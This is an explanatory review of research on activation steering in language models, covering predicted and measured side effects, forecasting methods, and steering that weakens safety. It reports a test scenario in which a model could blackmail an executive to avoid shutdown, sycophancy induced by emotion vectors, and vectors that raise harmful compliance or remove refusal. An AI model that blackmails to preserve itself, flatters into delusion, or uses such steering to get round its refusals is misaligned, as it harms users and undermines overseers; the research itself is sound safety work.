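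The main axis of variation among these vectors correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness, and another axis correlated at 0.66 with their ratings of intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since they expect that a simple model of word meanings might produce a similar structure. Human-like geometry could therefore reflect how people use emotion words without explaining the model's actions.

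To test behaviour, the team had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. For each emotion, they calculated the correlation between the vector's activation on each activity and that activity's rating. They then steered with 35 of the vectors. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the earlier correlations predicted the steering effects well (r = 0.85).

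This is stronger evidence of prediction than the 14-point comparison because it has 35 data points, all from vectors that the team built the same way in one deployed model. However, the team chose emotions with a wide range of correlations, which tends to make the overall relationship look stronger. More importantly, they predicted the effects from each vector's relation to the model's preferences, not from the angles between emotions or the resemblance to the human map.

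The human map was less informative about blackmail, a behaviour that matters for safety. In one test scenario, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, although they are at opposite ends of the pleasantness axis.

### Human-like spillover can be harmful

Spillover is human-like if it follows the pattern found in people's values. It is predictable if someone could have forecast it before steering, and harmless if it damages nothing the operator wants to keep. A high transfer score is evidence only that the spillover is human-like.

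A company might steer a sales assistant towards achievement to make its advice more ambitious, while also wanting it to keep its promises to customers. On the circle of 20 values, achievement is directly opposite "Benevolence: dependability", which means being reliable and trustworthy. If the effects of steering followed the circle perfectly, dependability would decrease more than any other value. The company could predict this from the theory, but the assistant would still become less dependable.

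The company would be better off with a vector that raised achievement and left the other values alone. If every value had such a vector, all 380 spillovers would be zero, and so would the continuous transfer score. The highest-scoring method could therefore do more damage to values the company needs than a lower-scoring one.

Raising a neighbouring value can be harmful too. "Benevolence: caring" is three steps from "Conformity: interpersonal", the value of not upsetting people, so the circle predicts that steering towards one will raise the other. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar effect with emotions: steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but the model steered towards "loving" called the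 paintings "a profound gift". A kind person might also hesitate to contradict someone in distress, and in an assistant that hesitation can reinforce a delusion.

Researchers can also predict spillover without a theory of human values, by measuring it in advance. In a small test with 20 questions, Pan and colleagues used prompts to make a model emphasise one of four values, and had a judge score its answers out of ten on each. Emphasising technology and economics lowered the accuracy score by 1.00 point, and emphasising social justice lowered it by 0.75. An operator with these figures would know what to expect from such a prompt, but would still have to decide whether the loss of accuracy was acceptable.

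Pan and colleagues suggest protecting a value by including its direction in the correction and requesting no movement along it. The sales company could do this for dependability, but it would still need to check the assistant's answers, because a lack of movement along a direction doesn't guarantee that behaviour stays the same. In the climate experiment, the model's emphasis on the three other values fell even though the team requested no movement along their directions.

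## Forecasting side effects before steering

To find out what a steering vector will change, an operator can steer the model, collect answers and score them on every behaviour that matters. This is slow when there are many behaviours, and it has to be repeated for each new vector. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this for 67 behaviours on three open models, which took about 128,000 answers per model. They then tested whether they could have forecast the results using only information from the unsteered model.

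### The cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours are mostly assistant habits, such as asking clarifying questions, writing tests for code, showing empathy, making jokes and refusing borderline requests. For each one, the team built a contrast-based vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B.

A side effect can appear only on prompts that allow it. A request for a scene about an astronaut, for example, gives a model no reason to refuse. The team therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and requests that might be harmful. For each pair of the 96 prompts and 67 vectors, they sampled four answers at each of five steering strengths, or 20 answers per pair.

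A larger judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Each score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for a rating of 2 and 0.4 for a rating of 3 give a score of 2.4.

For each prompt, the team fitted a straight line relating the score to the steering strength. The average slope over the 96 prompts is one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix:

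$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\text{slope}_{ijp}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the steered behaviour, $j$ is the behaviour that the judge scores, and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths used for $i$. If a score rises by 5 points per unit of strength and the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02, the width is 0.04 and the change $\Delta$ is 0.2 points. The team made each range as wide as possible without the text failing automatic checks for degeneration.

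The team dropped vectors that did not reliably change their own behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still measured how all 67 behaviours responded to the remaining vectors. Each vector could therefore affect 66 other behaviours, making 3,432 possible side effects in each Gemma model and 3,102 in Qwen.

If steering had no side effects, about 172 of the 3,432 tests would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the effects declared significant. It sets a stricter p-value cutoff when fewer p-values are small. In Gemma-3-4B, the cutoff was about 0.016, and 1,124 effects passed.

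The study also tested whether any push of this size would change the scores. Random directions moved them by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The random-direction test covered only six cells with one random seed, so it is much less thorough than the rest of the study, but the gap is large.

The measurements were fairly repeatable. Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a second judge from another model family ranked answers much as the first did (0.93). Agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and only four behaviours reached the team's pass mark, a correlation of 0.70.

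### One pattern behind most of the variation

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 on average for each steered behaviour. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected nine. The largest side effect in that model came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points on the four-point scale.

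Many of these effects follow a single pattern, in which the side effect is about $a_i b_j$. Here $a_i$ is how much the vector for steered behaviour $i$ makes the model elaborate, and $b_j$ is how much elaboration raises the score for behaviour $j$. A vector with $a = 2$ would raise the use of examples ($b = 0.4$) by 0.8 and lower brevity ($b = -0.3$) by 0.6, and a vector with $a = -1$ would have the opposite effects at half the size. A pattern of this form accounted for about 64% of the variance in all three matrices. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at the elaboration end of the pattern, and minimal answers and punchy copy are at the other.

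Length explains some of the variation in the matrix, but at most 19%, so the judge isn't simply giving longer answers higher scores. When the team removed the part of each score that length predicted in unsteered answers and rebuilt the matrix, the main pattern remained and accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance. Overlapping definitions don't explain the pattern either, because in unsteered answers the largest pattern among the 67 scores accounted for only about 10% of the variance.

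A single pattern is not enough to forecast every side effect, because something else accounted for more than half the size of 43% to 50% of the significant effects. The pattern mattered less for the four core safety behaviours in the two Gemma models, where it accounted for a little over 40% of the squared size of the significant effects, compared with about 70% overall. An operator who knew only that a vector makes a model wordier would therefore miss much of its effect on safety.

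### Effects that change sign when the roles are swapped

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. One plausible reason is that a thorough answer includes doubts along with everything else, whereas a model steered to disclose doubts may stop once it has stated them.

Such reversals, where the two effects have opposite signs, occurred in 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects both ways. There were 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen. The team retested these pairs, requiring both effects to be significant in the direction first observed. All 39 passed in Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of the 90 that could be tested in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 in Qwen.

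Similarity is the same in both directions, so no measure of it can predict both effects when steering value A changes B differently than steering B changes A. If the true effects are +0.3 and −0.1, the best single forecast for both is +0.1, which is 0.2 too low for the first and has the wrong sign for the second. Schwartz's circle has the same limitation because the distance between two values, such as tradition and stimulation, is the same in both directions.

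Ong and colleagues fitted a line from cosine similarity to the size of the side effect, leaving out one behaviour at a time and predicting its effects. Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. They also tried adjusted versions, including whitening, which rescales the activation space so that directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot count for less. The best version explained 23%, but they could identify the best one for each model only by looking at the measured side effects. Similarity to the refusal direction, which some teams use as a safety check, predicted side effects no better.

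Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. Any matrix of effects can be split into a symmetric part, which averages the two entries for each pair, and a remainder. The remainder accounted for 35% to 41% of the squared size of these matrices, and some of it must be noise. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore have explained about 60% of the variation, far more than cosine similarity did. Pairs with opposite signs also make up only 8% to 14% of the significant effects among steerable behaviours, so cosine similarity must be missing a lot even where the effects in both directions agree.

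### Following a vector through the layers

Cosine similarity compares two vectors at the layer where steering happens, but the model's answer depends on how later layers transform the change. Ong and colleagues built a forecaster to estimate that effect from unsteered text.

It has two parts. The first is a table of weights, $W$, that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation $h$ at the steering layer. The second is a linear probe, $r_j$, for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from that later activation. With constants $c$ and $b_j$, the predicted score is

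$$s_j \approx r_j \cdot (Wh + c) + b_j$$

Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v_i$. Subtracting the predicted score without steering removes $h$ and both constants, leaving

$$\text{change in } s_j \approx \alpha\,(r_j \cdot W v_i)$$

The strength $\alpha$ scales every forecast for a vector equally, so the team ranked the side effects by $r_j \cdot W v_i$. A positive number means steering should increase the behaviour.

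Take two behaviours whose steering vectors are $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.6. Let the probe for the first behaviour be (1, 0), the probe for the second be (0, 1), and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $WA = (1, 0.5)$. The probe for the second behaviour uses only the second number, so steering with $A$ should raise that behaviour by 0.5. For $B$, $WB = (0.6 - 0.8,\ 0.3 + 0.8) = (-0.2, 1.1)$. The probe for the first behaviour uses only the first number, so steering with $B$ should lower that behaviour by 0.2. From the similarity of 0.6 alone, we would have predicted an increase in both cases.

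The forecasts differ because each behaviour has two separate vectors. Its steering vector represents it when the operator changes it, and its probe represents it when it might change as a result of steering another behaviour. If the layers between steering and probing did not change activations and every probe were identical to its steering vector, the formula would reduce to cosine similarity.

A probe needs only examples of a behaviour in ordinary text, so the method also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer. It also needs little data. The team fitted everything for each model on between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers.

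The forecast is weakest in assuming that relationships in ordinary text still hold under steering. Both $W$ and the probes come from correlations. A probe may rely on a number in the activation that usually accompanies a behaviour but doesn't influence it. Steering may also produce combinations of activations that never occur otherwise.

### How good the forecasts are

The team tested the forecaster on behaviours whose measured side effects it had not used. In one test, they treated a steered behaviour as new and predicted how steering it would affect the others. In the other, they treated an affected behaviour as new and predicted how each steering vector would affect it. The table gives the range across the three models of the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

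| Method | What it requires | New steered behaviour | New affected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | Steering vectors, unsteered text | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.32 |
| Probes without $W$ | Unsteered text | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.29 |
| Full forecaster | Unsteered text | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.37 |
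| Copying the most similar known behaviour | A measured matrix | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.52 |

The forecaster beat ordinary cosine similarity in all six comparisons, five of them significantly. It beat whitened similarity significantly in four. Its correlations were still modest, at 0.27 to 0.39, while measurement noise alone would have limited them to about 0.8 to 0.9. They also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise well. With all 67 behaviours included, they fell to 0.16 to 0.30.

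Forecasts of direction look more useful. Among the tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted effects, the sign was right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But cosine similarity, tested in the same way, was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the team could not distinguish the two methods statistically. Their claim to have substantially beaten simple baselines on direction therefore holds against guessing the more common sign, but not against cosine similarity. Cosine similarity gives the same forecast whichever of two behaviours is steered, and it can still do this well because only a small minority of pairs have effects with opposite signs in the two directions. The forecaster clearly ranks effects better, and it also covers behaviours without a working steering vector.

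When a behaviour had both a large forecast effect and one of the largest real effects, the forecast had the right sign at least 90% of the time. However, the top tenth of forecasts included only about a fifth of the largest real effects, so a safety team that audited only the behaviours in that top tenth would miss most of the big changes.

The forecaster predicts the size of side effects poorly because size depends mainly on the affected behaviour, and some behaviours respond to almost any vector. The behaviour the judge scored accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the behaviour the team steered accounted for 5% to 15%. If an operator could check only five behaviours, choosing those with the largest average response to other vectors would find one of the largest effects 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecaster's choices. Computing these averages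 requires a measured matrix, so only a team that has already steered the same model many times can use them. Such a team could estimate size from the averages and direction from the forecaster.

The forecaster did better at ranking whole vectors by how much they disturb other behaviours. The length of $Wv$ had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with the total size of a vector's side effects. These correlations are partly due to differences in steering strength, because the team had used lower strengths for vectors that quickly degraded the text. Controlling for strength reduced the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer significant.

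Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When the team steered the model and gave the probes the real change in activations instead of the estimate from $W$, the correlations for new steered behaviours were 0.33 to 0.45, hardly better than the forecasts. When they refitted the probes to measured side effects of other vectors, the correlations rose to 0.65 to 0.70. The activations after steering contain the information, but probes trained on ordinary text don't extract it well. This resembles the earlier finding that a direction that detects a value may work poorly for changing it.

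The side effects of steering with sparse autoencoders also appear to be predictable only to a limited extent. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) used easily computed statistics about each feature to forecast how contained its effects would be. The forecasts worked in four combinations of model and dictionary, though less reliably in Gemma-2-2B than in GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B. The useful statistics differed between combinations, so a rule learned on one model may not carry over to another.

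### Perpendicular vectors still interfere

If overlap between steering vectors causes side effects, removing the overlap should remove the side effects. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with the Big Five personality traits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They built a steering vector for each trait and altered the vectors in several ways to make them less similar. The strictest method made all five perpendicular to one another while changing each as little as possible.

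GPT-4o-mini rated the models' interview answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows Llama's score when steered towards a trait minus its score when steered away from it.

| Steered trait | Original vectors: steered trait | Original vectors: largest other change | Perpendicular vectors: steered trait | Perpendicular vectors: largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
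| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The largest side effect shrank for three traits, grew for one and stayed the same for the fifth. It was still nearly as large as the intended effect. Fluency also fell. For extraversion, it went from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering towards the trait and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering away, although the first figure in each pair comes from the team's previous paper. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broad social axis, making it more open, agreeable and outgoing and less neurotic together.

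Perpendicular vectors can interfere because the side effect in the forecaster's formula depends on $r_j \cdot W v_i$, which need not be zero when $v_i$ and $v_j$ are at right angles. In the example with $A$ and $B$, removing the part of $B$ that lies along $A$ and restoring its length gives (0, 1). Multiplying by $W$ gives (−1, 1), so steering with the new vector would lower the first behaviour by 1, five times as much as before, because the overlap with $A$ had been offsetting most of the harm.

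The test also has a gap, because the strict method makes the five new vectors perpendicular to one another but not to the five original directions. If two original vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, each new one still has a similarity of about 0.32 to the other trait's original direction. This remaining overlap may cause some of the interference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Pan and colleagues required no movement along the original directions of other values, and the model's emphasis on those values still changed.

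*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports more success with the same five traits. It trains the vectors in sequence, so that each accounts for the shifts caused by earlier ones. The resulting vectors are close to perpendicular, and the paper reports that they control several traits independently. It mainly addresses vectors that disrupt each other when several are added at once. Bhandari and colleagues added one vector at a time and looked for changes in the other four traits, so both results can be right.

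### Reconciling this with the value experiment

Abootorabi and colleagues found that steering methods with more human-like value geometry also had more human-like spillovers, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two vectors explains at most 23% of their effects on each other. These results are compatible because the first compares whole methods and the second compares individual pairs of behaviours within a single method.

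A weak pattern among pairs can produce a clear difference between methods. Suppose CAA's spillovers have a correlation of only 0.2 with the similarities on Schwartz's circle. The circle would then explain 4% of the variation among spillovers, too little to forecast any one of them reliably. But across 380 ordered pairs, a correlation of 0.2 is about four standard errors above zero if we treat the pairs as independent, which is enough to distinguish CAA from a method with no pattern.

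The answer format also matters. The value experiment used forced choice, where the model picks one of two answers and has little opportunity to elaborate. In free text, the trade-off between elaboration and terseness accounted for most of the variation in side effects. Vectors for two unrelated behaviours can both make a model wordier, and the angle between them may not reflect this. Abootorabi and colleagues also subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average gain of each value before scoring the spillovers, whereas Ong and colleagues left those averages in the effects they tried to predict. Geometry may therefore predict which values rise more than others without predicting which values rise at all.

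Nobody has yet tested whether value geometry predicts spillover between individual pairs of values within one method. Abootorabi and colleagues note that their spillover scores don't use the angles between vectors, and they count the agreement between scores and angles as independent confirmation. But the scores can't show whether the geometry predicts spillover for individual pairs.

The experiment would use CAA on one model and compare the 380 measured spillovers with the 380 corresponding cosine similarities, leaving out one value at a time as Ong and colleagues did. The first comparison should use the original vectors and raw gains, because those are what an operator would add and observe. The second should use the same data with averages removed. Distance on Schwartz's circle and the forecaster with $W$ and probes could be compared on the same data. Comparing each spillover with its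 reverse would show how many pairs of values have effects with opposite signs.

The existing tables use only 20 test questions per value, so they are probably too noisy for testing forecasts, and even a perfect predictor would correlate poorly with them. The dataset could support a larger test. Hedonism has the fewest items, 296, of which 180 were used to build its vector. That leaves 116 for testing, minus any arguments also used to build another value's vector.

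If cosine similarity predicted the spillovers within CAA, that would be the first direct support for using value geometry to forecast them. If the circle predicted them but cosine similarity did not, the human-like pattern would have to come from something other than the angles between the vectors, such as topics that related values share in the test questions.

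## Steering that reaches its target and weakens safety

A steering vector can pass a test of its intended effect while making a model more willing to help with dangerous requests. Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests in one benchmark without steering, and to 42% when researchers steered it towards awareness of being a language model. Questions about self-awareness could not have revealed this change, because they don't ask for anything harmful.

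In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination, deliberately avoiding traits tied to refusal. They tested the vectors on six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer to a harmful request was safe, harmful or incomprehensible. The share of harmful answers is usually called the attack success rate, but "harmful compliance" describes it more directly.

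When the requests were asked plainly, steering typically changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points, so the self-awareness result is extreme. Changes were much larger when the requests included simple wording meant to get around refusals. Many increases exceeded 30 points and the largest was 57, while other vectors lowered harmful compliance by up to 50 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible. Among the Qwen models, the average change grew as model size increased from 3 to 14 billion parameters, but from 14 to 32 billion it fell with one kind of wording and rose with the other.

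A trait's name is a poor guide to how steering towards it affects safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally increased harmful compliance, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs or opposing LGBTQ rights reduced it. The anti-LGBTQ vector also made Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests, but a benchmark of only harmful requests would miss this and show a safety improvement. The self-awareness vector made Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests. These vectors seem to change how readily a model refuses any request, rather than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

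Vectors built for everyday purposes carry the same risk, according to two studies summarised in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026). *Steering Externalities* (Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that attempts to bypass a model's refusals succeeded more often when the model was steered with vectors that reduce refusals of innocent requests or keep answers in a structured data format. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025) found that even random vectors and single sparse-autoencoder features can weaken refusal. An operator therefore can't infer from a vector's purpose that it is safe.

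### Nine kinds of safety behaviour

Steering can damage behaviours other than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered models towards five safety goals and measured the effects on nine kinds of behaviour, using 18 datasets. Their main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Behaviour | What the tests measure | Steered? |
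|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Compliance with harmful requests | Yes, to remove refusal |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about groups | Yes |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped answers to questions about people | Yes |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Answers that conflict with a supplied text | Yes |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Claims with no support in the text or training data | Yes |
| Social behaviour | Sycophancy, brand bias, claims to human traits, prolonging conversations | No |
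| Reasoning | Simple, expert-level and long-document questions | No |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, quietly altering a user's opinion | No |
| Normative judgement | Moral dilemmas, political views | No |

The comparison covers five methods. CAA adds the average difference between contrasting activations at one layer. PCA also adds a vector at one layer, but uses the main axis of variation among those activations. LAT finds a similar axis from randomly paired examples and adds vectors at several layers. DIM computes an average difference, as CAA does, but removes the activation's component along it. ACE replaces that component with its typical value on the negative examples.

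Siu and colleagues call the overall size of the spillover "entanglement". (This is unrelated to the value entanglement that Cho and colleagues studied.) If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and there are $n$ datasets outside the steered behaviour, entanglement is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Changes of −12, +5 and 0 points on three datasets give an entanglement of about 7.5. Squaring removes the signs, so an improvement of 5 points counts as much as a loss of 5. Entanglement therefore measures how much a vector disturbs the model, and readers need the separate results for each dataset to tell whether the model became less safe.

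The clearest case of accidental harm comes from steering against hallucination, an uncontroversial goal. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting supplied texts reduced its hallucinations, but the steered model also complied with some harmful requests, showed far more explicit bias and did worse on moral dilemmas. This happened even when the researchers applied the vector only to prompts that seemed to need it. Steering for the same goal moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the benchmark, hallucination steering shifted political views by as much as 28 points to the left and 25 to the right of the unsteered model.

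Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap between the models' scores and a perfect score. It still changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen, and in Qwen implicit bias could improve while explicit bias got worse.

The refusal experiments differ from the others because they aimed to remove refusal, so they show what else changes when someone disables a safety behaviour. Sycophancy and attempts to prolong conversations consistently got worse. Moral judgement and explicit bias got much worse in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen, so removing refusal does not always make a model more bigoted or less moral. Siu and colleagues did not try to strengthen refusal. They note that earlier work found this makes models refuse everything, and the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

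Social behaviour was the most fragile category, with losses of up to 76%. Average entanglement for social behaviour and normative judgement exceeded 10 points in Llama and was about 5 in the other two models, but entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 in all three. A team that tested only the steered models' reasoning would therefore have missed almost all of these side effects.

One safeguard in the benchmark is a filter that rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without the filter, steering for refusal or hallucination was often more effective, but entanglement frequently more than doubled. Another safeguard is conditional steering, which steers only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering,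 with about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias, because questions about bias look much like ordinary instructions and the condition was met too often.

Siu and colleagues also rank methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement, which can rank weak vectors above stronger ones. A vector that closes 7% of the gap with a drift of 1 point scores 7, while one that closes 50% of the gap with a drift of 10 points scores 5. LAT scored above 7 for bias in Gemma and Qwen despite having little effect on it.

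### Whether harm in one area spreads to others

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions about power and society, an effect they called emergent misalignment. If steering vectors generalise in the same way, a vector taken from a narrow kind of unsafe behaviour could make a model broadly unsafe without any change to its weights.

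Cao and colleagues tested vectors derived from models with narrow unsafe training. They scored each steered model on two benchmarks that cover 16 categories of harmful request, counting an answer only if it was harmful and coherent. Without steering, Qwen3.5-27B gave no such answers. With a vector derived from insecure code, the rates on the two benchmarks were 23% and 35%, and harmful answers appeared in all 16 categories. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice also raised the rates.

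In all six models in the main comparison, steering raised the share of requests that received coherent harmful answers from less than 5% to between 11% and 62%. Vectors from models trained on secure code produced no comparable rise, so adding a vector produced by fine-tuning does not by itself cause the harm.

In every model, steering also led to more harmful answers than the unsafe fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can amplify the danger, and they note that the steered answers contained less irrelevant code. However, they applied the vectors well above their natural strength, so the comparison doesn't show that steering is inherently worse than fine-tuning.

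As steering strength increased, the rate of coherent harmful answers rose, then fell to zero. By then only 4 of 313 answers were coherent, so the rate fell because the model had stopped making sense, not because it had become safe again. A safety test run only at high strength would have given a misleadingly good result.

Earlier studies disagree about how far such effects spread. Cao and colleagues report that *The Rogue Scalpel* found limited transfer between domains for its vectors, but Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) found that vectors for writing vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how the vectors were built, and their own secure-code comparison supports the idea that construction matters. They did not run the more direct test of rebuilding the earlier vectors and comparing them on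 the same benchmarks.

"Misalignment" also may not be the right word for their result. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a model that had only lost its tendency to refuse would do badly in all 16 categories. Betley's team later distinguished emergent misalignment from this kind of failure, since a misaligned model may still refuse direct harmful requests while giving alarming answers to open questions. Cao and colleagues have good evidence that a narrow vector can weaken refusal across many subjects. Showing that it changes a model's wider goals or attitudes would require testing the model on questions that don't ask for harm.

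The origin of a vector matters to operators, as does its label. Cao and colleagues point out that people could store vectors in a shared database and retrieve them later. A safety evaluation of the original model would not cover a vector added afterward, so they recommend evaluating the model with the steering in place.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Many different vectors might weaken refusal because they share a component that works against it. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that they could control refusal in many chat models through a single direction. To find this refusal direction, researchers subtract the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones:

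$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $r$ makes a model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes the model more likely to comply. Adding a vector with a negative cosine similarity to $r$ therefore steers the model partly away from refusal, even if the vector was built for another purpose.

Li and colleagues measured this similarity for each of their vectors and compared it with the change in harmful compliance per unit of steering strength. They also subtracted the part of each vector along the refusal direction and repeated the tests. In the table, a negative correlation means vectors closer to the refusal direction lowered harmful compliance more.

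| Model | Correlation between similarity and change in harmful compliance | Average reduction in the effect after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.15 | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.93 | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | −0.93 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.92 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.95 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.94 | 19% |

The correlations are very strong in every model except the smallest, but they come from few vectors. The published correlation and p-value for Qwen2.5-3B imply about nine. The similarities also fall into two clusters, one positive and one negative. With so few points in two clusters, a high correlation mainly shows that the clusters differ, and is weaker evidence about whether small differences in similarity matter. The correlations cover only one kind of adversarial wording, the one that gave the clearest results.

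Removing the overlap is a causal test, and it shows a weaker effect than the correlations suggest. If the component along $r$ caused nearly all of the change in harmful compliance, removing it should have eliminated nearly all of that change, but about four-fifths remained in most models. Random variation in the scores may account for some of the remainder in Llama, where the average changes were only 2 to 5 points. It can't account for much in Qwen2.5-14B, where one average change fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

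Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, so that removing one leaves the others, or that later layers may turn what remains of the vector back into a change in refusal. Similarity to the refusal direction could then predict a vector's effect well even if the overlap causes little of it. Suppose the first number in an activation lies along the refusal direction, and later layers calculate the tendency to refuse as the first number minus 0.8 times the second. The vector (−0.2, 1) lowers this tendency by 1. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 1), which still lowers it by 0.8. If other vectors combine the two numbers in similar proportions, their similarity to the refusal direction will closely track their effects, although the overlap causes only about a fifth of each effect.

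*The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering with random vectors can weaken refusal. Overlap with the refusal direction at the steering layer is unlikely to be the reason, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, to any given direction.

### Why another study found no such relationship

Ong and colleagues found that a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction barely predicted the change in refusal. Three versions of the analysis on Gemma-3-4B gave correlations of 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05. If Li and colleagues' explanation applied, the correlation should be strongly positive, because vectors closer to the refusal direction should increase refusal.

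Ong and colleagues describe this as no positive correlation, which slightly overstates the evidence. The analysis used only 26 steered behaviours, and a rough 95% interval around 0.24 runs from −0.16 to 0.57. This interval rules out a relationship as strong as the one in the table, but not a moderate one.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **Measure of refusal.** Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to clearly harmful requests, often with adversarial wording. Ong and colleagues' refusal scores came mostly from prompts that gave the model little reason to refuse, and they state that they did not test resistance to attacks.
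- **Model size.** The relationship was missing in Li and colleagues' smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, and Gemma-3-4B is only slightly larger. Harmful compliance barely changed in that small model under the wording used for the correlations, so there was little for similarity to predict.
- **Choice of vectors.** Li and colleagues used a few traits, some with large effects on refusal, and built the vectors from multiple-choice answers. Ong and colleagues built theirs from contrasting prompts for a wider range of assistant habits.
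- **Steering strength.** Ong and colleagues calibrated strengths to avoid degraded text in their main experiments but used the same strengths for every behaviour in a smaller control experiment that contributed to these correlations. Li and colleagues applied every vector at fixed multiples of its original length.

Model size may be the simplest explanation, but no one has varied it while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would use Ong and colleagues' vectors on a larger model and measure harmful compliance with the requests Li and colleagues used.

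Either way, the similarity check has limited use. A strongly negative similarity is a reason to suspect that a vector weakens refusal, at least in the larger models that Li and colleagues tested. But a similarity near zero is not evidence of safety, as Ong and colleagues emphasise, because the steered model may refuse less for reasons the angle doesn't capture.

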